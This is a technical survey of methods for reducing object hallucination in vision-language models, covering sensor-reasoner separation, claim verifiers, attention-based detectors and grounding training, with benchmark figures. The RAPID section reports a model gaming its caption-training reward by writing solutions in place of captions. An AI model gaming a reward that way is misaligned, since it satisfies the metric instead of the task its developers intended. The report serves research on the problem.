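Trained VISTA's headline gain of 16.29 points on SpuriVerse is over a model that answers directly. Letting that model reason step by step closes most of the gap. A fairer comparison is with the best end-to-end result, which VISTA beats by 6.37 points. That margin is too large to be chance on 1,200 questions. However, SpuriVerse consists of questions that VLMs have got wrong, which may favour any system that works differently from them.

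On the other two tests, VISTA with this sensor does slightly worse than the best end-to-end model. One of the largest losses is on questions about how people and objects interact, where trained VISTA scored 70.1% and the trained end-to-end model scored 77.3%. The gap could be chance, since there were only 97 such questions, but it is consistent with the trouble detector-based captions had with verbs. Ye and colleagues limited their tests to everyday scenes because charts and scientific figures are hard to break down into short factual queries.

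When the sensor answered every query instead of refusing some, trained VISTA's score fell from 53.8% to 51.4% on SpuriVerse and rose from 76.4% to 77.3% on SeedBench. Both changes are small. Even without refusals, VISTA beats the best end-to-end score on SpuriVerse by about four points, so more of its advantage seems to come from separating the sensor from the reasoner and training the reasoner than from refusing queries.

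As with Neural Baby Talk's detector, a developer can replace the sensor without retraining the rest. When Ye and colleagues paired the trained reasoner with Gemma 3, the combination scored 43.9% on SpuriVerse, compared with 38.9% for Gemma 3 alone with step-by-step reasoning. On SeedBench, the combination scored lower, at 64.4% compared with 69.4%. VISTA was also slower, taking ten hours on one GPU to complete the 1,200-question evaluation, compared with two hours for the end-to-end model.

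### When the sensor hallucinates

VISTA's records are statements by a VLM, so they can contain the errors that the restriction is supposed to prevent. Annotators examined 100 wrong answers from trained VISTA. They attributed 56% to the sensor, which had given a false reply or handled a refusal badly, and 28% to the reasoner, which had, for example, guessed or made a logical error. In one case the sensor reported that a person was stretching out both arms when the correct answer was only one arm. The reasoner had no evidence against this report, and its answer was wrong too.

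Short, separate queries should still help somewhat, because hallucinations in captions tend to come late and lead to further ones, and a sensor that writes only a few words at a time has little earlier text to mislead it. But the wording of a query such as "Is there a chair at the table?" can suggest an answer and so bring the language prior back in, and some VLMs have a strong tendency to answer yes.

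Ye and colleagues show one case in which the reasoner answered correctly despite a sensor error. The photo shows two busts, and the question is how many people are in it. The sensor reported two sculptures, but three times it returned "Two" when queried for the number of people. Once, when queried whether there were any people, it returned "No". After ten steps the reasoner gave the right answer, zero.

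This is less reassuring than it looks, because the reasoner concluded there were no people as soon as it read about the sculptures, before any reply had said so. A photo of two sculptures can easily include a visitor. Ye and colleagues had also set the sensor to choose its most probable words every time, so repeating a query was unlikely to expose the error, and only different wording did.

*Gensors* (2025) describes a system that lets people define their own sensors by telling a multimodal model what to watch for. Hallucinations occasionally confused users and made it harder for them to check what a sensor was doing. As one remedy, the paper suggests running the same prompt several times under different settings and taking a majority vote. This helps if the errors vary from run to run, but in the case of the busts, a vote among the four replies about people would have chosen the wrong one.

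### Captions, tentative solutions and repeated questions

*Reasoning-Aligned Perception Decoupling for Scalable Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Gou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) separates perception from reasoning for a different purpose, which is to let VLMs benefit from newer language models without expensive retraining. In its system, RAPID, a VLM writes a caption relevant to the question and a tentative solution. A text-only reasoner then receives both, along with the question, and gives the final answer.

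RAPID, using Qwen2.5-VL-7B with Qwen3-8B as the reasoner, raised average accuracy on seven visual reasoning tests, mostly in mathematics and science, from 42.0% to 53.2%. Adding the reasoner without any training raised the average to 47.5%, almost half of the total gain. Training the VLM to write better solutions raised it to 50.5%, and training it to write better captions raised it to 53.2%.

In caption training, the VLM receives a reward of 1 when the reasoner reaches the correct answer from the VLM's caption. The VLM soon learned to earn this reward by solving the problem itself and writing the solution in place of a caption. Gou and colleagues therefore deducted 0.1 from the reward when the VLM's text led to a correct answer but contained no caption.

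Training the VLM to write captions with Qwen3-8B as the reasoner led to a lower final score (51.3%) than training it with a weaker reasoner (53.2%). Gou and colleagues suspect that a strong reasoner can succeed with a very brief caption, which teaches the VLM to leave details out.

RAPID's results show that a text-only model can answer hard visual questions from another model's report, but they are weak evidence about hallucination. A false detail in the caption does not affect the score unless it changes the answer. The tentative solution is also a free-form answer, so the reasoner directly receives any invented object in it.

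In *Mitigating Visual Context Degradation in Large Multimodal Models* (Jia, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a text-only reasoner first requests a general description of the image from a vision-language model, the observer. The reasoner then decides whether it has enough information and, if not, sends up to two rounds of three more specific questions. Neither model needs extra training. In one example, a puzzle about moving kangaroos between two parks, the observer first counted 15 kangaroos and revised this to 14 after further questions.

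The restriction is meant to counter the problem described earlier, that the image influences a model less as it reasons. Jia and colleagues counted how often a model mentioned new objects as it reasoned about an image. In an ordinary VLM, the number fell to almost zero after the opening description, while in their system it rose again each time the reasoner consulted the observer. The count shows that the system keeps returning to the image, but it doesn't measure whether the newly mentioned objects are actually there.

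With Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the observer and Qwen3-32B as the reasoner, the system scored 46.6% on MathVision, a test of visual mathematics problems, against 25.4% for the observer alone. The score dropped to 36.8% when Jia and colleagues turned off the reasoner's step-by-step thinking, so better mathematics, rather than better use of the image, accounts for much of the gain. Accuracy rose from 41.7% with one round of questions to 46.6% with two, then fell to 45.1% with three and 42.9% with four, perhaps because the extra replies added noise.

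### Smart homes and other sensors

The same design works without a camera. *Semantic Sensors* (Olwal, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes language models that interpret sensor data in homes, industrial plants and healthcare. Some of these sensors are much simpler than a VLM. A door switch, for example, has two states, and a program can record each change without any model recognising anything.

*SMH-Bench* (2026), a test of smart-home assistants, represents device states in a form that a program can check. After someone asks for lunch to be heated for five minutes, the oven's state should be "cooking", its mode "reheating" and its target time 300 seconds. If an assistant reports "the oven is on for five minutes", a program can compare that claim with these values.

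Other readings need more processing. A motion sensor that takes 200 readings a second produces 3,000 per channel in 15 seconds, which would be impractical to put in a prompt. In *RAVEN*, Biswas, Khan and Islam (2025) reduced windows of such readings to statistics such as the mean and skewness. They combined these with detected objects, image captions and transcribed speech in a text prompt, from which a language model wrote training questions and answers. The finished RAVEN model instead receives video, sound and motion as vectors, which leaves no readable record between the sensors and the answer. One of the paper's example questions, "Did the user place the object gently?", depends on a brief deceleration and the sound of impact. A text-only model could answer it only if the summary preserved that deceleration.

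*X-BCD* (2026) describes a system that looks for changes in people's routines at home. A statistical program condenses the sensor logs into typical routines and labels the changes with terms such as "drift", "disappeared" or "novel". A language model turns the routines into text and, in a separate step, interprets the changes under instructions to remain factual. *X-BCD* reports that this substantially reduces hallucination but does not remove the risk, and recommends adding a program that checks the text against the raw sensor values.

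The weak point of this approach is the language model's interpretation of the reports. A record might show that morning activity in the kitchen has stopped, and the model could easily write that "the resident has stopped eating breakfast". *Leveraging Large Language Models for Explainable Activity Recognition in Smart Homes* (2025) warns of a related problem, where a model invents a connection between readings to justify its conclusion. In the paper's experiments, the models always chose an activity from the permitted list and never produced an explanation with little basis in the readings, though subtler inventions are harder to notice.

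Sensor records also need rules. *MemFuse* (2026) sets out checks for a dataset of device events, including "Devices can only report what they can physically sense." A smartwatch may report a heart rate of 95, but an audio event from a watch listed without a microphone fails the check. The sensor's state also matters. *SmartBench* (2026), which tests language models on homes with faulty devices, includes data on the connectivity of a hallway motion sensor. If that sensor is offline, the lack of a motion record does not mean that nobody walked through the hallway, so an assistant needs a record that the sensor was working before it answers "no one has been there."

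### Evidence-closed prompting

All of these systems leave the final wording to a language model, so they need a way to stop it from going beyond the records. One method is evidence-closed prompting, in which the prompt supplies a set of facts and forbids the model to add others. Barla and de Berardinis (2026) used it in *Competency Questions as Executable Plans* to write stories for museum visitors about the 1985 Live Aid concert. Their facts came from a database instead of sensors, but the method would apply equally to perception records.

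The system plans each story as a series of questions, such as "What was [Artist]'s full setlist at [Event]?" People prepared a database query for each question in advance, so the language model does not affect what the system retrieves. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, selects facts from the results and turns them into one to three sentences. The system then logs a sentence-to-evidence map, which lists the facts that support each sentence. If a query returns too little, the system omits that part of the story.

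Barla and de Berardinis count a sentence as supported if it shares at least two content words with a retrieved fact and the overlap between their words is large enough. By this measure, between 71% and 76% of sentences had support when the model received only facts from the database. (The paper's text mentions a peak of 90.11%, but in its results table that figure is the share of retrieved facts that the story used.)

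The measure can fail a faithful paraphrase for using different words. It would also pass "There is no cup on the table" when the record shows a cup on the table, since programs of this kind usually ignore words like "no".

One error in the published examples would be hard to catch with a word count. One fact described a career-defining set in Philadelphia, and another described a different artist who flew by Concorde to play at both venues on the same day. The model merged them into a single sentence about "artists not specified in the context". Almost every detail came from the evidence, but a reader could easily take the two performers for one. The equivalent in the kitchen would be to combine a record of a person with a record of a knife and write that the person is holding the knife.

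### What code enforces and what a prompt requests

Developers can use a prompt to instruct a model not to do something, but only code can make it impossible. The systems above combine prompts and code in different ways.

| System | Enforced by code | Requested by prompt |
|---|---|---|
| VISTA (Ye and colleagues) | The reasoner gets no image; the sensor gets only the image and the current query; a parser accepts only a query or an answer | The six kinds of query, the refusals, short factual replies, no repetition of the user's question |
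| RAPID (Gou and colleagues) | The reasoner gets only text | What the caption contains, and how the reasoner uses the tentative solution |
| Observer and reasoner (Jia and colleagues) | The reasoner gets only text | The observer describes and does not solve; the reasoner decides when it has enough information |
| Smart-home routines (*X-BCD*) | A program reduces the logs to summaries and labels before the language model receives them | Factual wording, no unsupported clinical conclusions |
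| Live Aid stories (Barla and de Berardinis) | Fixed database queries; no text where the evidence is too thin | Use only the supplied facts |

In every row, code controls what the language model receives, and a prompt governs what it writes.

In VISTA's own examples, the models do not always follow their prompts. The reasoner's instructions forbid it to reveal or paraphrase the user's question, but in the busts example it sent the question to the sensor word for word three times. In the bus example, the sensor replied that the man was "possibly waiting to board", although its prompt tells it not to guess at intentions. Ye and colleagues compared the sensor's decisions on 100 queries with human judgments and found that it should have refused 14% of the queries it answered.

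A developer could move more of this into code, for example by making the reasoner choose from a fixed menu of commands, such as "count" or "colour" followed by an object, and rejecting anything else. Ye and colleagues preferred ordinary language because some queries can't be expressed with fixed commands. A menu would also not prevent false replies, and a form that requires a value can lead a model to invent one.

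The final answer is harder to control. A program can require each sentence to cite a record, check that the record exists, and compare numbers in the sentence with numbers in the record. But if the model writes "a cup of coffee" and cites the record of the cup, the citation passes these checks even though the sensors detected only a cup. To catch that error, some component has to break the sentence into claims and judge each one by its meaning.

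## The case for letting the model speak and checking each claim

If a program can detect when a sentence goes beyond the evidence, a developer may not need to restrict what the assistant writes. The VLM can write freely from the image, and a verifier can remove any sentence that fails its check.

The best argument for this approach is that most of a free-form answer is right. In *Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification for Mitigating Object Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2026) examined 1,531 object claims that LLaVA-1.5-7B had made about 500 photos, and 1,158 of them named something that was there. In *HaloProbe*, Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026) had the newer Qwen3-VL describe photos, and only 8% of the objects it named were absent. To stop this minority of false claims, a restriction requires a sensor record for every claim, and it also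 removes many correct verbs and relations from the answer.

The advantage is less obvious for objects. If the verifier for the invented kitchen is the same detector with the same threshold of 0.5, it deletes the knife from the free-form answer along with the bowl and the chair, leaving exactly the objects in the restricted answer. Checking can still keep the rest of the sentence, and it can count the VLM's confidence in the knife as evidence alongside the detector's score of 0.41. The free-form answer also gives an open-vocabulary detector a list of things to search for.

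Verifiers differ in when they check and what evidence they use. Some check a finished answer, while others stop the VLM partway through and make it rewrite. The evidence can come from an outside program that examines the image, or from signals inside the VLM as it writes, such as how much weight it gives to the image.

### Woodpecker

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Woodpecker*, described one of the first systems to check finished answers against an image. Suppose a VLM writes "A person sits at a wooden table with a cup and a bowl." Woodpecker would process the sentence in five steps:

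1. A language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, extracts the main objects: person, table, cup and bowl.
2. The same model writes questions about them. It always includes whether an object is there and how many there are, and it can add others, such as what the table is made of.
3. Grounding DINO answers the questions about presence and number. BLIP-2, an older model for questions about images, answers the rest. Yin and colleagues chose it because it gave shorter answers with fewer hallucinations than the VLMs of the time.
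4. The system turns the answers into statements, such as "There is no bowl."
5. GPT-3.5-turbo rewrites the original sentence to agree with the statements and adds the coordinates of a box after each object.

The statements in step 4 resemble perception records, except that the system collects them only for things the VLM has already mentioned. *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, points out that each component can be an existing model or a set of hand-written rules, so nothing needs training.

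Yin and colleagues tested four VLMs on a small version of POPE, with 300 questions for each way of choosing the absent objects. The models are long out of date, but the pattern in the results is still instructive. These are the percentages before and after correction when the absent objects were random:

| Model | Accuracy | Recall | Share of "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 86.0 → 87.7 | 84.0 → 78.7 | 48.0 → 41.0 |
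| MiniGPT-4 | 54.7 → 85.3 | 34.7 → 77.3 | 30.0 → 42.0 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 62.0 → 86.3 | 94.7 → 78.0 | 82.7 → 41.7 |
| Otter | 72.3 → 86.7 | 91.3 → 78.7 | 69.0 → 42.0 |

The four models perform very differently before correction and almost identically after it, probably because Grounding DINO's detections then determine the answers and the VLM's own answer hardly matters. This greatly helps a weak model like MiniGPT-4, but it lowers recall for the other three, meaning that some of their correct "yes" answers became "no". On questions of this kind, Woodpecker behaves like a restricted assistant.

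Woodpecker's effect on longer descriptions seems much smaller. *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reprints a later comparison in which it lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-s from 50.0% to 45.8% and its CHAIR-i from 15.4% to 14.8%.

### Four queries for one object

A detector's score depends on the wording of the query. A round shadow might score fairly high for "bowl" but not for "a photo of a bowl". Ren and colleagues designed Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification to address this weakness. Their system uses a fixed vocabulary with synonyms to find the objects mentioned in a finished answer, then sends four queries for each one to OWL-ViT, an open-vocabulary detector. For a bowl, the queries are "bowl", "a photo of bowl", "an image containing bowl" and "bowl in the scene".

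Each query returns several boxes with scores. The first part of the verification score is the average of the four top scores:

S_sem = (s_1 + s_2 + s_3 + s_4) / 4

The second part measures whether the four queries found the same thing. The system links two top boxes if the area they share is at least half of the area they cover together, and takes the largest linked group:

S_spa = ρ × u × d

Here ρ is the share of the four queries in that group, u is the average overlap between its boxes, and d measures how clearly each query preferred its top box to its second choice (0.5 means no preference, and values near 1 mean a strong one). If no two boxes agree, u is set to 1/4. The final score is the geometric mean of the two parts:

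S = √(S_sem × S_spa)

Suppose, using invented numbers for the kitchen, that the queries for the cup have an average top score of 0.55 and all land on the same spot, with u and d both 0.9. Then S_spa is 0.81 and S is about 0.67. For the bowl, one query scores 0.40 but the average is 0.20, and only two of the boxes overlap, with u and d both 0.6. S_spa is then 0.18 and S is about 0.19. A threshold of 0.4 would keep the cup and remove the bowl. Fixed editing rules delete the removed object's phrase, or replace it with something neutral if deleting it would break the sentence.

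For yes/no questions, the detector's evidence only shifts the VLM's answer:

new margin = original margin + λ × (S − τ)

The original margin is the VLM's score for "yes" minus its score for "no", τ is a threshold, and λ sets the detector's weight. The answer is "yes" if the new margin is at least zero. Suppose λ is 3 and τ is 0.4. If the VLM's margin for the knife is a confident 2, the answer is still "yes" when S is only 0.3, because the new margin is 1.7. If its margin for a bowl is only 0.2, an S of 0.19 changes the answer to "no". Under a restriction, by contrast, the VLM's confidence has no effect.

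### What the deletions cost

On the 500 photos, LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIR-s fell from 49.4% to 32.8% and its CHAIR-i from 13.8% to 8.2%. Two other models' scores fell by similar proportions. But deleting anything from a caption tends to lower CHAIR, so Ren and colleagues also deleted the same number of object claims at random, which lowered CHAIR-s to 43.4% and CHAIR-i to 12.5%. Deleting claims without a verifier therefore achieved more than a third of the improvement in CHAIR-s and about a quarter of that in CHAIR-i.

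The spatial part of the score contributed little to the captions. Averaging the four top scores and ignoring the boxes gave a CHAIR-s of 33.0% and a CHAIR-i of 8.8%. The spatial part helped somewhat more on a hard set of yes/no questions, raising accuracy from 80.5% to 82.0%.

The system rejected 464 claims, although CHAIR labelled only 373 of the clear-cut ones as hallucinated. Even if it had caught every hallucination, it would also have rejected dozens of correct claims, and since it missed some hallucinations, the true number must be higher. The yes/no results show the same trade-off. LLaVA's accuracy rose from 79.9% to 83.1% on POPE's adversarial questions but fell from 90.3% to 88.5% on the random ones. In one of the harder sets, a λ of 2 corrected 240 answers but made 109 correct ones wrong. Raising λ to 5 made so many more correct answers wrong that recall dropped from 84.9% to 72.1%.

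Agreement between the four queries is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because they all go to one detector. If OWL-ViT mistakes a round lid for a bowl, it may well return the lid for all four queries. The method can also give a real object too low a score when the object appears more than once. With two knives on the table, the detector may return different knives for different queries, which lowers the score. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this problem, as well as problems with small and partly hidden objects.

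The check is cheap, at least. The 500 captions took 6,276 detector calls, which added 15.9% to the running time.

### Stopping a word as it forms

A verifier that checks only the finished answer may have to catch errors that earlier errors caused. Rohrbach and colleagues observed that a hallucinated cat can lead to a hallucinated chair, and deleting the cat doesn't remove the chair. Yang and colleagues therefore check each object as the VLM writes it. Their method, Verifier-Guided Decoding, uses the VLM's attention as evidence instead of a second vision model.

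Attention is how a language model draws on earlier tokens when it computes the next one. Each layer contains several heads, and each head divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens so far, including the visual ones. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so 1,024 heads in all. For each head, Yang and colleagues record two numbers at the word for an object:

g = total attention to the visual tokens

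s = attention to the first token of the sequence

The first token contains no information about the photo. Heads tend to put their unused attention on it, so researchers call it a sink. Adding three measures of the model's confidence in the word gives 2 × 1,024 + 3 = 2,051 numbers for each mention of an object.

When a model hallucinates an object, it attends less to the image on average. Attention to the sink rose in 455 heads and fell in 569, so averaging it across heads is uninformative. Yang and colleagues hid 180 objects that were in the photos, one at a time, and compared the effect with hiding an equal area elsewhere. In one head, attention to the image fell from 0.264 to 0.206 and attention to the sink rose. In another, attention moved from the sink to the words the model had just written. They suggest that some heads search for the object and others continue the sentence, and that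 the second kind takes over when the object is missing.

The verifier gives each of the 2,051 numbers its own positive or negative weight:

risk = σ(w · φ + b)

Here φ is the list of numbers, w the list of weights, b a constant, and σ a function that converts the sum into a value between 0 and 1. This is logistic regression with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. The training data were about four thousand object mentions from LLaVA's captions, labeled as hallucinated or not using CHAIR's rules.

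If the risk is above a threshold, the system discards the word and returns to the saved state just before it. It then sets the probability of the object and its synonyms to zero, and the VLM continues from there. After "A person at a table with a", the VLM might replace a rejected "bowl" with "cup" or with "plate", which the verifier would then check. The developer chooses the threshold on separate images so that, for example, 90% of correct mentions pass, but there is no statistical guarantee that the same share will pass on new images.

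### How well the verifier works

Researchers use AUROC to measure detection without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated mention gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yang and colleagues report values from 0.927 to 0.939 across six VLM configurations, each with its own verifier. The model's confidence alone reaches about 0.70, and a verifier that used only confidence slightly increased hallucination.

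AMBER-G, the part of the AMBER benchmark in which a model writes descriptions, measures both CHAIR and coverage. The table gives the CHAIR percentage first and then coverage, for thresholds set to keep 90% and 70% of correct mentions.

| Model | No verifier | Keeping 90% | Keeping 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 7.8 / 51.0 | 4.4 / 50.8 | 2.8 / 38.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 7.4 / 68.4 | 1.9 / 55.6 | 1.8 / 40.4 |
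| Shikra-7B | 11.4 / 51.1 | 4.3 / 47.4 | 3.4 / 37.3 |

The paper's main result is the first row at 90%, where CHAIR falls by 43.6% and the descriptions keep 99.6% of their coverage. Such a small loss of coverage is surprising, because the verifier rejects about one correct mention in ten. Perhaps the rewritten text names other objects that are there, or the description had already covered the rejected objects.

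The result does not hold for the other two models. Qwen2-VL, which has the best scene coverage of the three, loses almost a fifth of that coverage at the same setting. It is also the most recent, so its results are more relevant to a developer in 2026.

In a test on 4,500 images from *nocaps*, the 90% setting raised the average time per caption from 1.69 seconds to 2.73. The verifier left 85.3% of the captions alone, so a minority of captions accounts for most of the delay.

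### Trained by CHAIR and judged by CHAIR

Yang and colleagues evaluated the verifier on images it had not seen in training, but they used CHAIR's rules to produce both the training labels and some of the test scores. If those rules count a real coffee table as an error because nobody labelled it, the verifier learns to reject coffee tables and scores higher for doing so. A high AUROC then partly measures how well the verifier reproduces CHAIR's labels.

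Yang and colleagues partly answered this with the *nocaps* images, for which people had confirmed whether particular objects were present. Without retraining, the verifier reduced the share of captions naming an object that people had marked absent from 8.90% to 7.89%. This drop is too consistent to be chance, but it is only about 11% in relative terms, whereas CHAIR-s on COCO fell by about 30%. The tests are not quite comparable, because the *nocaps* captions averaged only 12 words and the COCO descriptions about 100, and hallucinations tend to appear late in a description. Still, the verifier improved least on this test, which is the fairest one. The stricter setting reduced the share to 5.04%, but coverage fell from 20.0% to 15.5%.

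### What the internal signals respond to

A more basic objection is that the verifier has no independent view of the image, because it relies on the attention of the same model that made the mistake. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined seven methods that score each word using a model's internal signals, on 5,000 COCO images and six VLMs, in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*. They left out methods that train a classifier, so they did not test Verifier-Guided Decoding itself, but two of the seven methods also rely on attention.

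One baseline ignores both the image and the words and treats objects as more suspect the later they appear in the caption. It had an average AUROC of 0.797, or 0.805 when position was divided by the caption's length. The best of the seven methods averaged 0.813. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, position divided by length beat all seven. The baseline was weaker on newer models, scoring 0.742 on Qwen3-VL against 0.793 for the best method.

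A method could match this rule by chance or because it responds to position itself. To find out which, Chen and colleagues deleted the sentences before an object, which moved it earlier in the caption, and in a separate test replaced them with uninformative text of similar length. For the two attention methods, position accounted for 93% and 98% of the drop in the hallucination score. When they replaced the photo with a blank grey image and kept the caption, these two methods did almost as well as before on LLaVA-1.5-13B, although a method that checks objects against the photo should fail completely without it.

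A claim's position in a description helps predict whether it is hallucinated because VLMs usually describe large, obvious things first. When Chen and colleagues asked for the smallest and least obvious elements first, as a blind user might, hallucinations appeared earlier. With that prompt, the two attention methods performed close to chance on LLaVA-1.5-13B.

They also tested which hallucinations the VLM still produced with a blank image. Those must come from language, while the rest depended on the photo. Methods that read attention or other internal states clearly outperformed simple measures of confidence on the hallucinations that came from language, but had no consistent advantage on those that depended on the photo. If the vision encoder has turned a dark shape into something chair-like, its output supports the word "chair", and the model's internal signals may look normal.

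Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *VisER*, give examples of how support for an absent object can arise. In one photo, a VLM named toothbrushes that weren't there but fit the bathroom and the preceding text. In another, it named an absent ski, and the support came from poles in the image and the way a person was moving. Their method compares support from the image with support from the preceding words and also looks for evidence specific to the object. Its average AUROC on COCO was 0.849 across four VLMs, against 0.813 for the best earlier method.

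### Does this sink Verifier-Guided Decoding?

Some of the verifier's success comes from two shortcuts, the kind of object and the position, but most of it probably doesn't depend on them. Yang and colleagues found that the two together gave an AUROC of 0.794, well below the verifier's 0.935. When they compared only mentions of similar objects at similar positions, the verifier still reached 0.882.

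Zohrabi and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion with a different detector. They found that a model often attends to the image at least as much when it produces a hallucinated word as when it produces a correct word at the same position. Averaged over whole captions, correct words get more attention to the image because they tend to come earlier, when that attention is higher (an instance of Simpson's paradox). The average across heads is therefore misleading, but individual heads are informative. The detector's AUROC fell only from 0.935 to 0.921 when information about position and repetition was removed, but fell to 0.828 when attention was removed.

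HaloProbe, their detector, keeps the two kinds of evidence apart. One classifier, f, learns from examples balanced so that position and repetition cannot predict the answer. A second, g, uses only position and repetition. The probability that an object is really there is then

p = f × g / (f × g + (1 − f) × (1 − g))

For instance, if f is 0.3 and g is 0.9, p is about 0.79, so a mention with weak internal evidence can still pass if it comes early in the caption.

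To see whether the separation matters, Zohrabi and colleagues built a test of unusual cases, with hallucinations near the start of a caption and correct objects near the end. A classifier trained in the ordinary way got 52.7% right, barely better than chance. HaloProbe got 62.3%, far below its usual 90%. Yang and colleagues also train their verifier in a fairly ordinary way. Position is not one of its inputs, but attention varies with position, so the verifier could well lose accuracy too when an assistant describes small objects first or answers in an unfamiliar format.

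For standard descriptions, the approach also works on newer models. Zohrabi and colleagues marked the objects that HaloProbe rejected and told GPT-5 to delete them and change nothing else. Qwen3-VL's CHAIR-s dropped from 24.8% to 12.2%, while an F1 score that combines correctness with coverage stayed at 74.6. Both training and testing used CHAIR labels and COCO images, so the earlier caution applies here too.

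### The claims that go unchecked

Most of this work is about whether objects exist. Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification and Verifier-Guided Decoding check only that, so they would accept the earlier example's false claim that a person is drinking from an untouched cup. They would also accept a claim that gets an object's colour wrong.

A restricted assistant leaves out claims that have no record, whereas an assistant with a verifier keeps claims that the verifier never examined. Users may not realise this, and labelling the answer "checked" would make it worse, because they would reasonably assume the label covered the drinking as well as the cup. Deleting part of a claim can also leave an unsupported remainder. If the chair is removed from "a person sitting on a chair", the claim that the person is sitting remains, though there may be nothing for them to sit on.

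Among the systems above, only Woodpecker checks claims about colours, positions and actions. It gets its answers to these questions from BLIP-2, which can hallucinate, as can the VLM that VISTA uses as its sensor. Zohrabi and colleagues argue that their detector could also cover attributes and relations if it scored pairs, such as an object and its colour, instead of single words.

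## The case for one model that sees and speaks

Restriction and checking both rely on a second program to limit what the VLM says to what the image shows. Supporters of training a single model instead reply that the second program often captures less of the image than the VLM does. Their case rests on the information that written reports lose and on a set of training methods, some of which work better than others.

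### What a report leaves out

Suppose someone takes two photos of the invented kitchen, one with a full cup and one with an empty cup, and asks of each, "Is there anything left to drink?" The detector returns the same record, "cup, 0.78", both times. A language model that receives only these records can't tell the photos apart, however well it reasons. A developer could add a sensor for fill level, but that wouldn't help if the next user asked whether the cup was about to fall off the table.

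Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Reasoning After Perception Means Reasoning Without Vision* that ordinary VLMs have a similar weakness. Developers train vision encoders to match images with text, which favours whatever is easy to put into words. An encoder that keeps the fact that a cat is on a table may still lose the exact way two lines cross, and the language model then has to reason without that detail.

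To test this, Gao and colleagues built tasks that are easy to check by eye but hard to describe. One uses 150 images in which the scenery forms the letters of a hidden word. The word is readable when the picture is small, but a larger version looks like an ordinary scene. None of the 15 models tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, found a single word on the first attempt. With 32 attempts per image, one model found one word. For one picture, Gemini described a castle on a cliff, said it could find no text, and gave "castle" as the hidden word.

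Gao and colleagues then trained different parts of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on such images. Training only the language model left the first-attempt score at 0%, while training only the vision encoder raised it to 86.7%. The encoder was therefore the bottleneck for this task, but the improvement did not carry over to tasks with a different visual style.

All 15 models receive the image directly, so these results count against today's single models as well as against restriction. Gao and colleagues want a new kind of model whose reasoning can steer the vision encoder as it works, and they acknowledge that no existing architecture fully does this. They limit their claim to matters such as geometry, precise counting and partly hidden objects, and consider reasoning in text appropriate for captions and most questions about what an image shows.

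They support the argument with a formula for the largest possible error:

error ≤ L × (detail lost in the encoder + detail lost in conversion to the language model's format)

Here L is a constant that measures how strongly the answer depends on the detail. An upper limit can't show that errors must occur, so Gao and colleagues add the two-cups argument: if images with different answers have the same representation, no later step can be right about both. But they assume only that the conversion brings such images close together, and a language model can still separate representations that are close but not identical. The detector's records of the two cups are identical, so the argument is stronger against a detector than against a VLM.

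### Asking again

A restricted reasoner can request details that the first report left out, so nobody has to list every useful distinction in advance. In VISTA, for example, it could follow "Can you see a cup?" with "Is the cup full?", and the two photos might then produce different replies.

When a sensor's encoder has lost a detail, changing the image can sometimes restore it, but asking a new question can't. *SemVink* (2025) describes tests with hidden words and objects, much like those of Gao and colleagues. VLMs recognised between 0% and about 5% of them at full size, and 91% to 100% after the researchers shrank the images to between 32 and 128 pixels. The encoders could evidently handle these shapes at the right scale, without retraining or a new architecture.

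A program that resizes images would work equally well in a restricted system or a single model. Both would need something to trigger it, and an assistant that has just described a castle on a cliff has no obvious reason to shrink the picture.

### Teaching a model to point

To be trusted without a detector, a single model should at least be able to find the objects it mentions. Developers commonly use two tasks to train this ability. In referring-expression tasks, the model receives a description such as "the cup nearest the person" and has to return a bounding box, or it receives a box and has to describe what is inside. In grounded captioning, it writes a caption that includes box coordinates for each object. The reasoning is that a model that has to locate a chair is less likely to mention one that isn't there.

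Geigle and colleagues tested this idea directly in 2024. They built VLMs around three language models, Llama-3 8B, Phi-3-mini and Vicuna 7B, and trained four versions of each: with neither task, with each task alone, and with both. Training was otherwise the same. They then collected the models' short captions for about 5,000 COCO images and 5,400 images from Objects365, a collection with labels for 365 kinds of object that the models had not seen in training. The table gives CHAIR-i, which they computed with a looser way of matching words to labels.

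| Language model | COCO, neither task | COCO, both tasks | Objects365, neither task | Objects365, both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 3.8% | 3.6% | 14.5% | 12.5% |
| Phi-3 | 3.3% | 3.7% | 13.0% | 12.3% |
| Vicuna | 3.7% | 3.6% | 12.4% | 12.6% |

Llama-3's improvement on Objects365 is the only sizable one. For a second measure, one model splits each caption into separate facts and another checks them against the image. Scores on this measure changed by less than 1.5 percentage points in all six comparisons.

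The models did learn to locate described objects. On one standard test, Vicuna found the right region for 61.9% of descriptions after training on referring expressions, and for 73.7% after training on both tasks. Despite this improvement, it did not name fewer objects that were absent from the image.

On yes/no questions about objects outside COCO's 80 categories, training on both tasks raised Llama-3's accuracy from 58.2% to 61.3% on adversarial questions but lowered it from 78.5% to 67.6% on random ones. A model that had just become more likely to answer "no" would show this pattern, because it would correctly reject some plausible but absent objects and miss more real ones.

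Geigle and colleagues also had the models write boxes into their captions when answering. On Objects365, CHAIR-i fell by 0 to 1.9 points for the three main models. On COCO, it changed by about half a point at most, sometimes for the worse. The captions also became less complete on COCO, where coverage fell by 5 to 7 points from around 55%, a loss of roughly a tenth of the objects they had covered.

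The boxes also didn't stop the models from inventing things. One model mentioned a woman in a painting of a vase and oranges, and drew a box for her. In another image, it put a box around a rhino and called it an elephant.

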